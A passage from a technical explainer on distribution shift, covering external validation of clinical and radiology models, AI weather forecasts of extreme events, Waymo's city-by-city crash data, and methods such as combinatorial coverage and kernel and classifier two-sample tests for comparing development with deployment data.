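Some of these losses reflect which patients were tested. Epic's end-of-life model had an AUROC of 0.82 among adults aged 65 or over, but 0.73 among people with metastatic cancer. In a general population, many of the pairs compared to calculate the AUROC contain a very ill person and a fairly healthy one, who are easy to rank. There are fewer such pairs when everyone has advanced cancer, so the AUROC can fall even if the model estimates each person's risk as well as before. The readmission model's worst result, 0.51, also came from a narrow group of 467 patients receiving antibiotics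 at home or in clinics after leaving hospital.

### Radiology

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested diagnostic imaging algorithms on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data than on their developers' own data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Another 2022 review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall of 6% among 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

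Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with a larger loss in performance. Neither the size of the development data set nor the number of hospitals that contributed to it made a significant difference, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. The researchers also warned that not every gain proves a model works widely. The largest gain came from a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward cases.

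Reviews of narrower fields often report smaller differences. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, the pooled AUROC was 0.93 for internal tests and 0.90 for external ones. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 review of models that detect age-related macular degeneration in eye photographs, compared nine studies with external validation to five without. Average sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes the models detected, was 91% in the studies with external validation and 90% in the others.

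These averages come from different models in different studies, so the difference between them is not the performance loss of any particular model. Teams that arrange an outside test may also build better models to begin with, which would hide a real fall in performance. The before-and-after comparisons in Yu and colleagues' review avoid this problem.

### Schizophrenia trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, had unusually good data for separating ordinary overfitting from the effect of new conditions. They used five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 usable patients, to train models that predicted who would be in remission after four weeks. The trials used the same symptom scale and recorded similar facts about patients at the start, from which the researchers derived 217 inputs.

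The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on patients who reached remission and its accuracy on those who did not. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Train on one trial, test on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
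| Train on four trials, test on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The models' performance fell from 0.72 on their training data to 0.60 when cross-validated within the same trials, because they had fitted noise in the training data. New conditions cannot explain this drop, which was two thirds of the total. Performance fell by another 0.06, to 0.54, when the models were applied to another trial. Guessing would score 0.50, so the second drop removed 60% of the cross-validated models' advantage over guessing.

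The researchers suggest three causes. The patients may have differed too much, since one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults. The trials may also have lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Finally, the outcome may depend on details of recruitment and treatment that are constant within a trial, so a model trained on that trial could not learn their effects. The first explanation is probably incomplete, because predictions carried over poorly even between the most similar trials. Training on four trials at once gave the models more varied data but did not help.

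### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Hospitals differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely identify why a model performs worse at a new one. Weather researchers have more control, because they can remove one kind of event from the training data and leave the rest unchanged.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours, then repeats the step to forecast several days. They trained it on records from 1979 to 2015 in five versions:

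- one with all the data
- one without strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) anywhere
- one without an equally large random selection of other weather
- one without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- one without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained each version from five random starting points and tested all 25 models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower, and this version's training data contained no tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa). The central pressure of Hurricane Lee in 2023 fell below 970 hPa. Nearly all the forecasts from the full version also fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980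 hPa for the full five days, so a forecaster would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. The version with random gaps in its training data did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

Extrapolation from one ocean basin to another partly worked. The versions trained without strong storms from one basin, but with strong storms from others, correctly forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify. Many of the pressures they forecast were well below 970 hPa. They were usually less accurate than the full version, but the results were similar for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms.

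Even the version of FourCastNet that failed was trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms did not help because temperature differences between air masses drive them, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and the relation between pressure and wind also differs. A developer who checked only the range of pressures would have wrongly concluded that the training data covered the Category 5 storms.

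The usual tests would not have revealed the failure. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of the model on ordinary weather, and all three had similar scores. The version trained without strong cyclones also did as well as the others on weak ones. The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to have the same problem because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test any.

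Hassanzadeh says in Smart Cities Dive (2026) that the team's later work on Dubai's 2024 rainfall supports the more encouraging half of the result. That rainfall had no precedent in Dubai but resembled events in other regions. Forecasts can also get worse when a storm behaves unusually, even if its strength is not a record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse when a typhoon suddenly changed direction.

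### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined real record-breaking weather instead of removing data. They compared three AI models with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often places would break their records and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the new record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

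Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that the same pattern would appear even if the models extrapolated perfectly. Each of the three AI models gave a single forecast, and developers had trained such models to predict roughly the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model that predicts the average perfectly would forecast 38°C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the average temperature is 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low on average. On days above 41°C, it is 3.9°C too low on average. The forecast is unbiased over all such days, but it appears to get worse as the threshold rises because the researcher has selected days that turned out hot.

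A fairer test uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability for each outcome, and scores it on every day. One common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of a 30% chance of a record scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not, and a lower average is better. Both false alarms and missed records worsen the average.

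Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, for forecasts two to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles forecast record heat and cold better at almost every lead time. For heat, their advantage grew as the records became more extreme, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer lead times.

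Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same for heat in every region they studied, and weather station measurements confirmed it. That check matters because Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing the data set used as the true weather could reverse the ranking of single forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of 178 tropical cyclones, found that two AI ensembles in operational use had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than worldwide.

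These results refute the general claim that AI forecasts fail beyond historical records, but they are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined a record separately for each place and calendar month. A temperature that breaks the May record in one town may be normal there in July, or normal in May somewhere hotter, so the models could have learned from similar conditions. The version of FourCastNet that failed had no comparable tropical storms from any ocean in its training data. A closer comparison would remove the worst heat everywhere from an AI ensemble's training data, which none of these studies did.

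### Why rankings can survive when scores fall

The best-known early evidence of falling scores comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, later called ImageNetV2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

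Much of the fall in accuracy came from how the researchers chose the new images. They tried to match the difficulty of the old images by checking how often human annotators agreed with each label. With only a few annotators per image, some ambiguous images got high agreement by chance and entered the new test, making it harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, which left only about 3.6 percentage points of the average 11.7-point fall unexplained.

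WILDS, a collection of ten data sets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, used shifts that occur in practice. One model was trained to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of new images from those hospitals and 70.3% of images from another hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

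*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared hundreds of models on many pairs of test sets. On most pairs, models that did better on familiar data also did better on the new data, and the results lay close to a straight line once the researchers rescaled the axes.

A line like this can leave the ranking intact while every score falls. Suppose that

new accuracy = 1.1 × old accuracy − 20 points.

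Models that scored 80%, 75% and 70% on the old test would score 68%, 62.5% and 57% on the new one. Each loses 12 to 13 points, but they stay in the same order because the slope is positive. Subtracting 30 points instead of 20 would lower every score without changing the order or the correlation. Scores drop like this when the new cases are harder for all the models. A buyer could use the old test to choose the best of the three models, but would be wrong to expect that model to be 80% accurate on the new cases.

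The line fits well when models' scores range from 50% to 85%, but it is little help in choosing between models with nearly equal scores, such as the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

Sometimes accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two for the tumour images in WILDS. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data, and argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed how wrong labels can cause this. A model can fit mislabelled training cases by relying on irrelevant features, and if those features change in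 the new setting, the model that fitted its training data most closely may perform worst.

### Typical losses, and which results get published

In radiology, the median loss was below 0.05, but probably only slightly, since 49% of the algorithms lost at least that much. For a model with an AUROC of 0.90, a loss of 0.05 is an eighth of its advantage over guessing. Epic's models lost between 3% and 56% of that advantage, and the schizophrenia models lost 60%. One typical figure is unlikely to cover all of these cases. The measured loss can also depend heavily on test design, as it does for maps made with different data splits and for language models.

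Variation in a model's performance between settings may matter more to a hospital than the average loss. Epic's deterioration model lost only 0.01 in AUROC on average, but its AUROC ranged from 0.63 in 500 patients with COVID-19 to 0.85 in surgical patients at one hospital. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, found an average AUROC of 0.794 in outside tests but attributed 96% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. A hospital that subtracted the average loss from a vendor's figure could still get an estimate far from the model's actual performance there.

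Choosing the model with the highest test score can also make performance appear to fall later, even if conditions stay the same. Suppose a team builds twenty models, each with a true AUROC of 0.80, and tests them on samples small enough to give a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 0.856 on average. If the team publishes that model and someone tests it again on similar patients, its AUROC will appear to fall by almost 0.06 on average. Selection may explain some of the losses in radiology, because journals and developers prefer models with high scores.

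Published results can understate or overstate how much performance falls. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may leave poor results unpublished, which would make the true losses larger than the reviews suggest. But Koh and colleagues chose data sets for WILDS partly because performance fell on them, and left out several shifts that had barely reduced it. WILDS is therefore useful for studying failures but not for estimating how common they are.

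Most models are missing from this evidence. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 new clinical prediction models a year, whereas Yu and colleagues found 86 radiology algorithms with outside tests in more than six years of publications. To estimate the typical loss in performance properly, researchers would need a random sample of models in use, which none of the reviews had, and a commitment from hospitals to publish every result.

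## Describing the deployment conditions and the tested range

People could have found the causes of some of these losses without running a new test. Epic and the University of Michigan defined sepsis differently, and a search of FourCastNet's reduced training data would have shown that it contained no strong tropical cyclones. The practical work therefore starts with two written records that have the same fields, one describing what the developer tested and the other describing how the buyer intends to use the product.

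### The two records

Suppose that the company and Hospital B fill in the records like this:

| Field | Tested at Hospital A | Intended at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 1.0 of the model, run on stored records | Version 1.2, built into the hospital's record system, with an alert for high-risk patients |
| Population | 2,000 patients aged 40 to 79, all with complete blood tests | Every patient aged 40 or over, including those with missing tests |
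| Inputs and equipment | Blood results from one make of analyser | Blood results from another make |
| Place | A large city hospital | A small rural hospital |
| Period | 2023 and 2024 | From January 2027 |
| Users and workflow | Nobody saw the predictions | Nurses see each alert and can order treatment |
| Outcome and labels | Illness within a year, as judged by two specialists | Illness within a year, according to billing codes |

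A performance claim applies to whatever produced the score. A model, the software built around it, and that software with a nurse checking its alerts are different objects, even if they share a product name. The software can have a different error rate from the model, and the nurse's checks change the error rate again.

The description of the population should be a rule that someone else could apply to the hospital's records and get the same patients. "Adult inpatients" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether someone who stayed three hours counts. The rule should also state any exclusions, such as the early sepsis cases left out of the test of Epic's second model.

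The last two rows are easy to overlook because they don't describe the patients. If a nurse acts on an alert and the treatment prevents the illness, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm. Billing codes may also miss illnesses that specialists would have found, which would make the model appear less accurate at Hospital B even if it worked equally well there.

The company and the hospital need to fill in the two records together. The company knows which version it tested and how it chose the patients, but only the hospital knows its own patients and routines. Once they have both records, they can deal with each difference separately. Hospital B could buy the same make of analyser, or switch the model off for patients aged 80 or over. The company could rerun its test with version 1.2. They can't remove the difference between 2023 and 2027, so for that row they need either evidence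 that the model's performance is stable over time or a claim that covers only the earlier period.

### When two good studies do not add up

In July 2026 Reynolds proposed a formal version of this comparison, called a projectibility audit. "Projectibility" comes from Goodman's work on induction and refers to whether a result justifies a particular conclusion about unobserved cases. The audit describes each end of an inference with five fields:

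⟨object, population, conditions, outcome, period⟩

Here "conditions" covers the equipment, place, users and workflow in the hospital table. The audit is meant for arguments that combine several studies, where the cases that one study reaches should be the cases from which the next one starts. Its central principle is that two well-supported inferences need not form a well-supported chain:

C₁ is warranted and C₂ is warranted ⇏ C₁ followed by C₂ is warranted

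Separate studies can each be correct without supporting a claim about the whole process. Suppose a language model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a product that searches for its own sources. A law firm could not conclude from these results that the reviewed memos are reliable. If the product overlooks a decisive court ruling in 20% of memos, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the final memos will be defective. Neither result reflects this problem, because the first study did not test searching and the second did not count missing rulings.

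A chain can also fail when all five fields match. Reynolds describes systems whose benchmark scores predict how many defective drafts they produce, and reviewers who catch 90% of the defects overall. The following invented numbers show what can go wrong if each of two systems drafts 200 memos:

| System | Defective drafts | Defects that reviewers catch | Expected to remain at a 90% catch rate | Actually remain |
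|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | 90 | 88 | 9 | 2 |
| High benchmark score | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Both | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The weaker system mostly invents citations, which reviewers notice, but the stronger system mostly omits rulings, which reviewers miss. The stronger system therefore leaves four times as many defects in the final memos, even though the benchmark correctly predicts that it writes better drafts and the 90% catch rate is also correct. To combine the two results, the firm would need to know that reviewers are equally likely to catch a defect from either system. It cannot establish this by comparing the written records. It would need to know how the systems fail or have a report that gives the catch rate for each one.

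Testing the final product directly is often simpler. Reynolds gives the example of an invented law firm that wants a research assistant for two kinds of request. Before testing, the firm decides to accept the assistant for a kind of request only if the 95% upper confidence bound on defects in the reviewed memos is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains. For questions about termination clauses, 1 of 200 memos has a defect and the bound is 2.35%, so the claim is supported. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of 200 have a defect and the bound is 3.11%, so that claim is unresolved. For questions about notice periods, 18 of 200 have a defect and the claim is defeated. A claim about next year's version is unresolved because nobody has tested it.

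The firm's test replaces the developer's benchmark as evidence for the firm's decision. It does not confirm that the benchmark predicts defects, because a single product has only one benchmark score.

### Operational design domains

In automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the written list of conditions under which it is designed to operate, which might include certain cities, types of road and kinds of weather. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is part of any safety claim, and that extending the claim beyond it requires additional evidence.

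An operational design domain is a decision about where the system should operate, while the tested range depends on how many test cases exist. A company can add snow to the domain in an afternoon, but it may need several winters to collect enough test cases to add snow to the tested range.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published unusually detailed evidence. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. In the five metropolitan areas it analysed, they were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. A breakdown that Waymo published with data to March 2026, when the total was 220.6 million miles, shows how much the result varies by city:

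| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |
| All | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate, so the percentage reduction depends heavily on how often people crash in each city. If Waymo's cars kept their average rate of 0.71 in a new city where the human rate was 2, the reduction would be about 65%.

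Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect which parts of each city its cars use most, much as Hospital B could reweight accuracy by age. It could not make a similar adjustment for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. The comparison also does not cover driving in significant snow, because the cities in it had none.

Waymo includes a city in the comparison only when its cars have driven enough miles there to support an estimate. Waymo (2025) left out Atlanta because of limited mileage, even though the company had no reported crashes there. By March 2026 its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and Waymo included the city.

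In its method for the March data, Waymo excludes freeways from the human benchmark and says it focuses on surface streets because its freeway mileage is limited. The September announcement does not divide the 270 million miles by road type. Unless the method changed between March and June, the 82% figure therefore applies to surface streets, and it would be wrong to describe it as 270 million miles of evidence about freeway safety.

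Waymo's cars were nevertheless carrying passengers on freeways. In early November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. After the November ban, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

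Neither the ban nor the crash comparison counts against the other, because they concern different roads and different outcomes. Driving into a closed lane where people are working is dangerous, but it enters the crash statistics only if the car hits something or someone is hurt. A reader who compared the two records would see both differences without any statistics.

### Why a minimum and maximum are not enough

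The record for Hospital A gives an age range of 40 to 79. Even with a range like this for every input, checking whether each value in a new case lies between the lowest and highest tested values can wrongly count the case as covered by the test or wrongly exclude it.

Suppose all the test cases lie on a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). Both coordinates run from −1 to 1, so a rule that checks each coordinate's range separately accepts the centre of the circle, although no test case is near it. The rule also accepts the point (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle. Day length and sea temperature can follow a similar pattern. In much of the northern hemisphere, sea temperature lags a couple of months behind day length, so when there are 12 hours of daylight, the sea is close to its coldest (in March) or its warmest (in September). Twelve hours of daylight and an average sea temperature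 are both common, but they seldom occur together.

With many inputs, the rule also rejects perfectly ordinary cases. Take 2,000 test patients and one new patient from the same hospital. For any one input, the new patient is equally likely to have any rank among the 2,001 values, so the chance of a new minimum or maximum is 2 in 2,001. If the model has 1,000 independent inputs, the chance that the new patient stays within all the ranges is

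(1,999/2,001)^1,000 ≈ 37%.

The rule would therefore flag 63% of patients from the very hospital that supplied the test data.

### The convex hull

A common alternative is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. Every point in it is a weighted average of data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Many researchers call predictions inside the hull interpolation and those outside it extrapolation.

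The hull solves only part of the problem with the circle. It excludes the point (0.9, 0.9), but it still includes the centre, which has no data but is halfway between any two opposite points. It also excludes new points on the circle, where all the data lie. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that, for distributions of this kind, each new point lies outside the hull of the others with probability 1, however many there are.

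This becomes a practical problem in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the convex hull of the others approaches 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and approaches 0 if N is smaller. That threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

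They found the same pattern in three standard collections of images. They used a neural network or a random formula to compute numbers from each image, kept a few of those numbers, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 numbers per image, 81% to 95% of the test images fell inside, depending on the collection and the method. With 30 numbers, 0% to 22% did. Real images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, so practically every new image lies outside the hull.

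Real data may vary in far fewer ways than their number of inputs suggests, as photographs of faces do, but this helps keep new points inside the hull only if the data lie in a flat subspace. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, keeping new points inside the hull still took exponentially more data when the points lay on a single curve that bent through many dimensions. Checking whether a new point is in the hull is useless when there are fewer cases than inputs. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the hull is then flat, so a new point will almost never be in it, just as a random point in a room will almost never lie exactly on a given sheet of paper.

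Balestriero and colleagues argue that whether an image falls inside or outside the convex hull of the training data does not indicate how well a model will generalise, since models perform very well on images outside it. This does not make the idea of a tested range meaningless, even if nearly every prediction is an extrapolation.

That conclusion undermines the hull as a definition of the tested range, but not the idea of a tested range. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained did far worse on heavily pixelated images than on ordinary ones. Nearly all the ordinary images were already outside the hull, so being outside it cannot explain the difference. The images differed in pixelation, a condition that anyone can name and test. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", which suggests that a case's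 distance from the hull may be more informative than whether it lies outside. Measures of distance and density for single cases build on this idea.

Nobody can show that a test covered every combination of a thousand inputs, so anyone describing a tested range has to choose a shorter list of conditions. If the list leaves out something important, such as the make of the scanner, the range will look complete when it isn't.

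### Counting missing combinations

Once there is a short list, software engineers can find the gaps in it with a method called combinatorial coverage. They divide each continuous variable into bands, such as age groups, then list every pair of values that occurs in the data, or more generally every set of t values. A case described by k factors contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a version that compares two data sets. If S is the set of combinations in the source data and T is the set in the target data, then

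set difference coverage = number of combinations in T but not in S ÷ number of combinations in T.

Despite the name, a low value is good. A value of 0 means every combination in the target data also occurs in the source data, and 1 means none do. Developers can use training data as the source to see which combinations the model could have learned from, or test data to see which combinations the model's test score covers.

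Suppose Hospital B has switched the model off for patients aged 80 or over and wants to check the rest. It chooses three factors with two values each: age (40 to 64 or 65 to 79), admission (planned or emergency) and kidney function (normal or reduced). There are 12 possible pairs of values, and all of them occur at Hospital B. The test at Hospital A included both values of every factor, but only these four kinds of patient:

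- aged 40 to 64, planned admission, normal kidneys
- aged 40 to 64, emergency admission, normal kidneys
- aged 40 to 64, emergency admission, reduced kidney function
- aged 65 to 79, planned admission, normal kidneys

Three pairs are missing:

| Missing combination | Test patients at Hospital A | Share of the remaining patients at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 to 79, emergency admission | 0 | 25% |
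| Aged 65 to 79, reduced kidney function | 0 | 20% |
| Planned admission, reduced kidney function | 0 | 10% |

The set difference coverage is 3/12, or 0.25. Checking one factor at a time would have found no gaps. It would also have missed the gap in FourCastNet's reduced training data, which contained tropical weather and very low pressures, but never together. A similar table for a driverless car could have separate rows for construction on a surface street and on a freeway.

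Checking larger combinations of conditions reveals more gaps, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to cover. Ten factors with four values each have 720 possible pairs, 7,680 sets of three, and more than a million complete combinations, of which 2,000 patients could cover at most 0.2%. Choosing t, the size of the combinations to check, therefore requires judging how many conditions are likely to interact. Expert knowledge can help, for instance if a doctor knows that kidney function and age together change the meaning of a blood test.

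*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which data sets with greater coverage produced better models, but *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised applications of coverage to deep learning. The coverage figure gives every combination the same weight, whether it describes a quarter of the patients or one in ten thousand. It also counts a combination as covered after a single case, which is far too few to estimate accuracy. Hospital B should therefore list, beside every combination, including the covered ones, the number of test patients and the share of its own patients who fit it.

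## Comparing development data with deployment data as a whole

Hospital B can count combinations of a few chosen conditions, but its patients may differ from Hospital A's in ways nobody thought to list. Statistically comparing the two hospitals' records can reveal some of these differences. The comparison uses only the inputs, so Hospital B can run it before it knows which patients will fall ill.

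### Means, missing values and category shares

A sensible way to start is with a table that has one row for each input. For a numerical input such as haemoglobin, the row gives the mean and standard deviation at each hospital. For a categorical input such as type of admission, it gives the share of patients in each category. Because inputs have different units, analysts often divide the difference in means by the standard deviation. If mean haemoglobin is 13.5 g/dL at Hospital A and 12.9 g/dL at Hospital B, with a standard deviation of 1.5 g/dL, the standardised difference is 0.4.

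Every row should also give the share of missing values. If a blood result is missing for 2% of patients at Hospital A and 30% at Hospital B, the model will often run on a value filled in by the software at Hospital B. Comparing only the recorded values would not reveal this.

Some large differences come only from how the data were recorded. If mean glucose is 18 times higher at one hospital, its laboratory probably reports milligrams per decilitre and the other reports millimoles per litre. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the inputs can produce the same shift in the data. Hospital B can fix a software fault, but if its patients really are different, it needs more evidence about the model.

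### Testing one variable at a time

Even two random samples from the same hospital differ slightly by chance. A two-sample test assumes that both data sets come from the same distribution (the null hypothesis) and calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one. This probability is the p-value. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

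For categories, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test:

X² = sum over cells of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are the counts each hospital would have if both had the same shares of emergency and planned admissions. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 patients at Hospital A are emergency admissions, and 1,100 of 2,000 at Hospital B. The expected counts at each hospital are then 1,050 emergency and 950 planned admissions, so X² is about 10.0 and the p-value is about 0.0015.

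For numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of cases at or below each value v:

D = max over v of |F_A(v) − F_B(v)|

The share of patients under 65 differs by 50 percentage points between the two hospitals, so D for age is at least 0.5. If the hospitals had the same age distribution, samples of 2,000 patients from each would give a D above 0.043 only about 5% of the time.

Testing many inputs leads to false alarms. With 100 independent inputs and no real differences, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so an input needs a p-value below 0.0005 to count as significantly different. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the inputs are correlated, but it makes small differences harder to detect. The KS threshold rises from 0.043 to about 0.064,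 and the difference in emergency admissions no longer counts as significant.

One-variable tests also miss changes in which input values occur together. Suppose half the patients at each hospital have anaemia and half have reduced kidney function. At Hospital A, every patient has both conditions or neither, while at Hospital B every patient has exactly one. Testing each condition separately finds no difference between the hospitals, although no patient at Hospital B has the same combination of conditions as any patient at Hospital A.

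### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare all the inputs together. Their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two data sets in the average of any function f from a chosen set F of smooth functions:

MMD = max over f in F of (average of f at A − average of f at B)

Nobody has to search through the functions. For suitable sets F, the answer depends only on a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two cases are. A common kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

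MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B.

If the distributions are the same, patients from different hospitals are on average as similar as patients from one hospital, and MMD² is zero.

In the anaemia example, suppose each condition is coded as 0 or 1 and σ is 1. Two random patients from Hospital A match on both conditions half the time (k = 1) and differ on both half the time (k = e⁻² ≈ 0.135), so the average k is 0.568. The average at Hospital B is the same. A patient from one hospital always differs from a patient at the other in exactly one condition (k = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368). MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368, or 0.40, and the test can detect the difference that the separate tests missed.

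A permutation test then checks whether the observed MMD² is larger than chance would produce. The analyst pools the patients, shuffles the hospital labels, recalculates MMD², and repeats this 999 times. Under the rule in *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024), the observed value is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds the 50th largest of all 1,000 values, including itself. The false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information under the null hypothesis. If some patients have several records, the analyst should shuffle patients instead of records.

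The result depends on the kernel. Gretton and colleagues note that one simple polynomial kernel cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails, whereas the kernel above can detect any difference, given enough data. Inputs need comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distances. The standard calculation compares every pair of cases. With 2,000 patients from each hospital, that is about 8 million pairs, and with 200,000 from each, it is about 80 billion. Faster approximations exist.

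### Training a classifier to tell the data sets apart

If a classifier can tell which hospital a patient came from, the distributions must differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this idea into a test:

1. Take equal numbers of development and deployment cases, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and hold out a balanced part.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
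4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out cases.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

Without the balance, a classifier could score 90% by always answering "Hospital A" when 90% of the cases came from there. With n held-out cases, the standard error of pure guessing is √(0.25/n), so

z = (accuracy − 0.5) / √(0.25/n) = 2√n × (accuracy − 0.5).

Only accuracy above 50% is evidence of a difference, so a z above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

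| Held-out cases | Accuracy | z | 95% confidence interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 1.2 | 46% to 66% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 3.8 | 53% to 59% |
| 100,000 | 51% | 6.3 | 50.7% to 51.3% |

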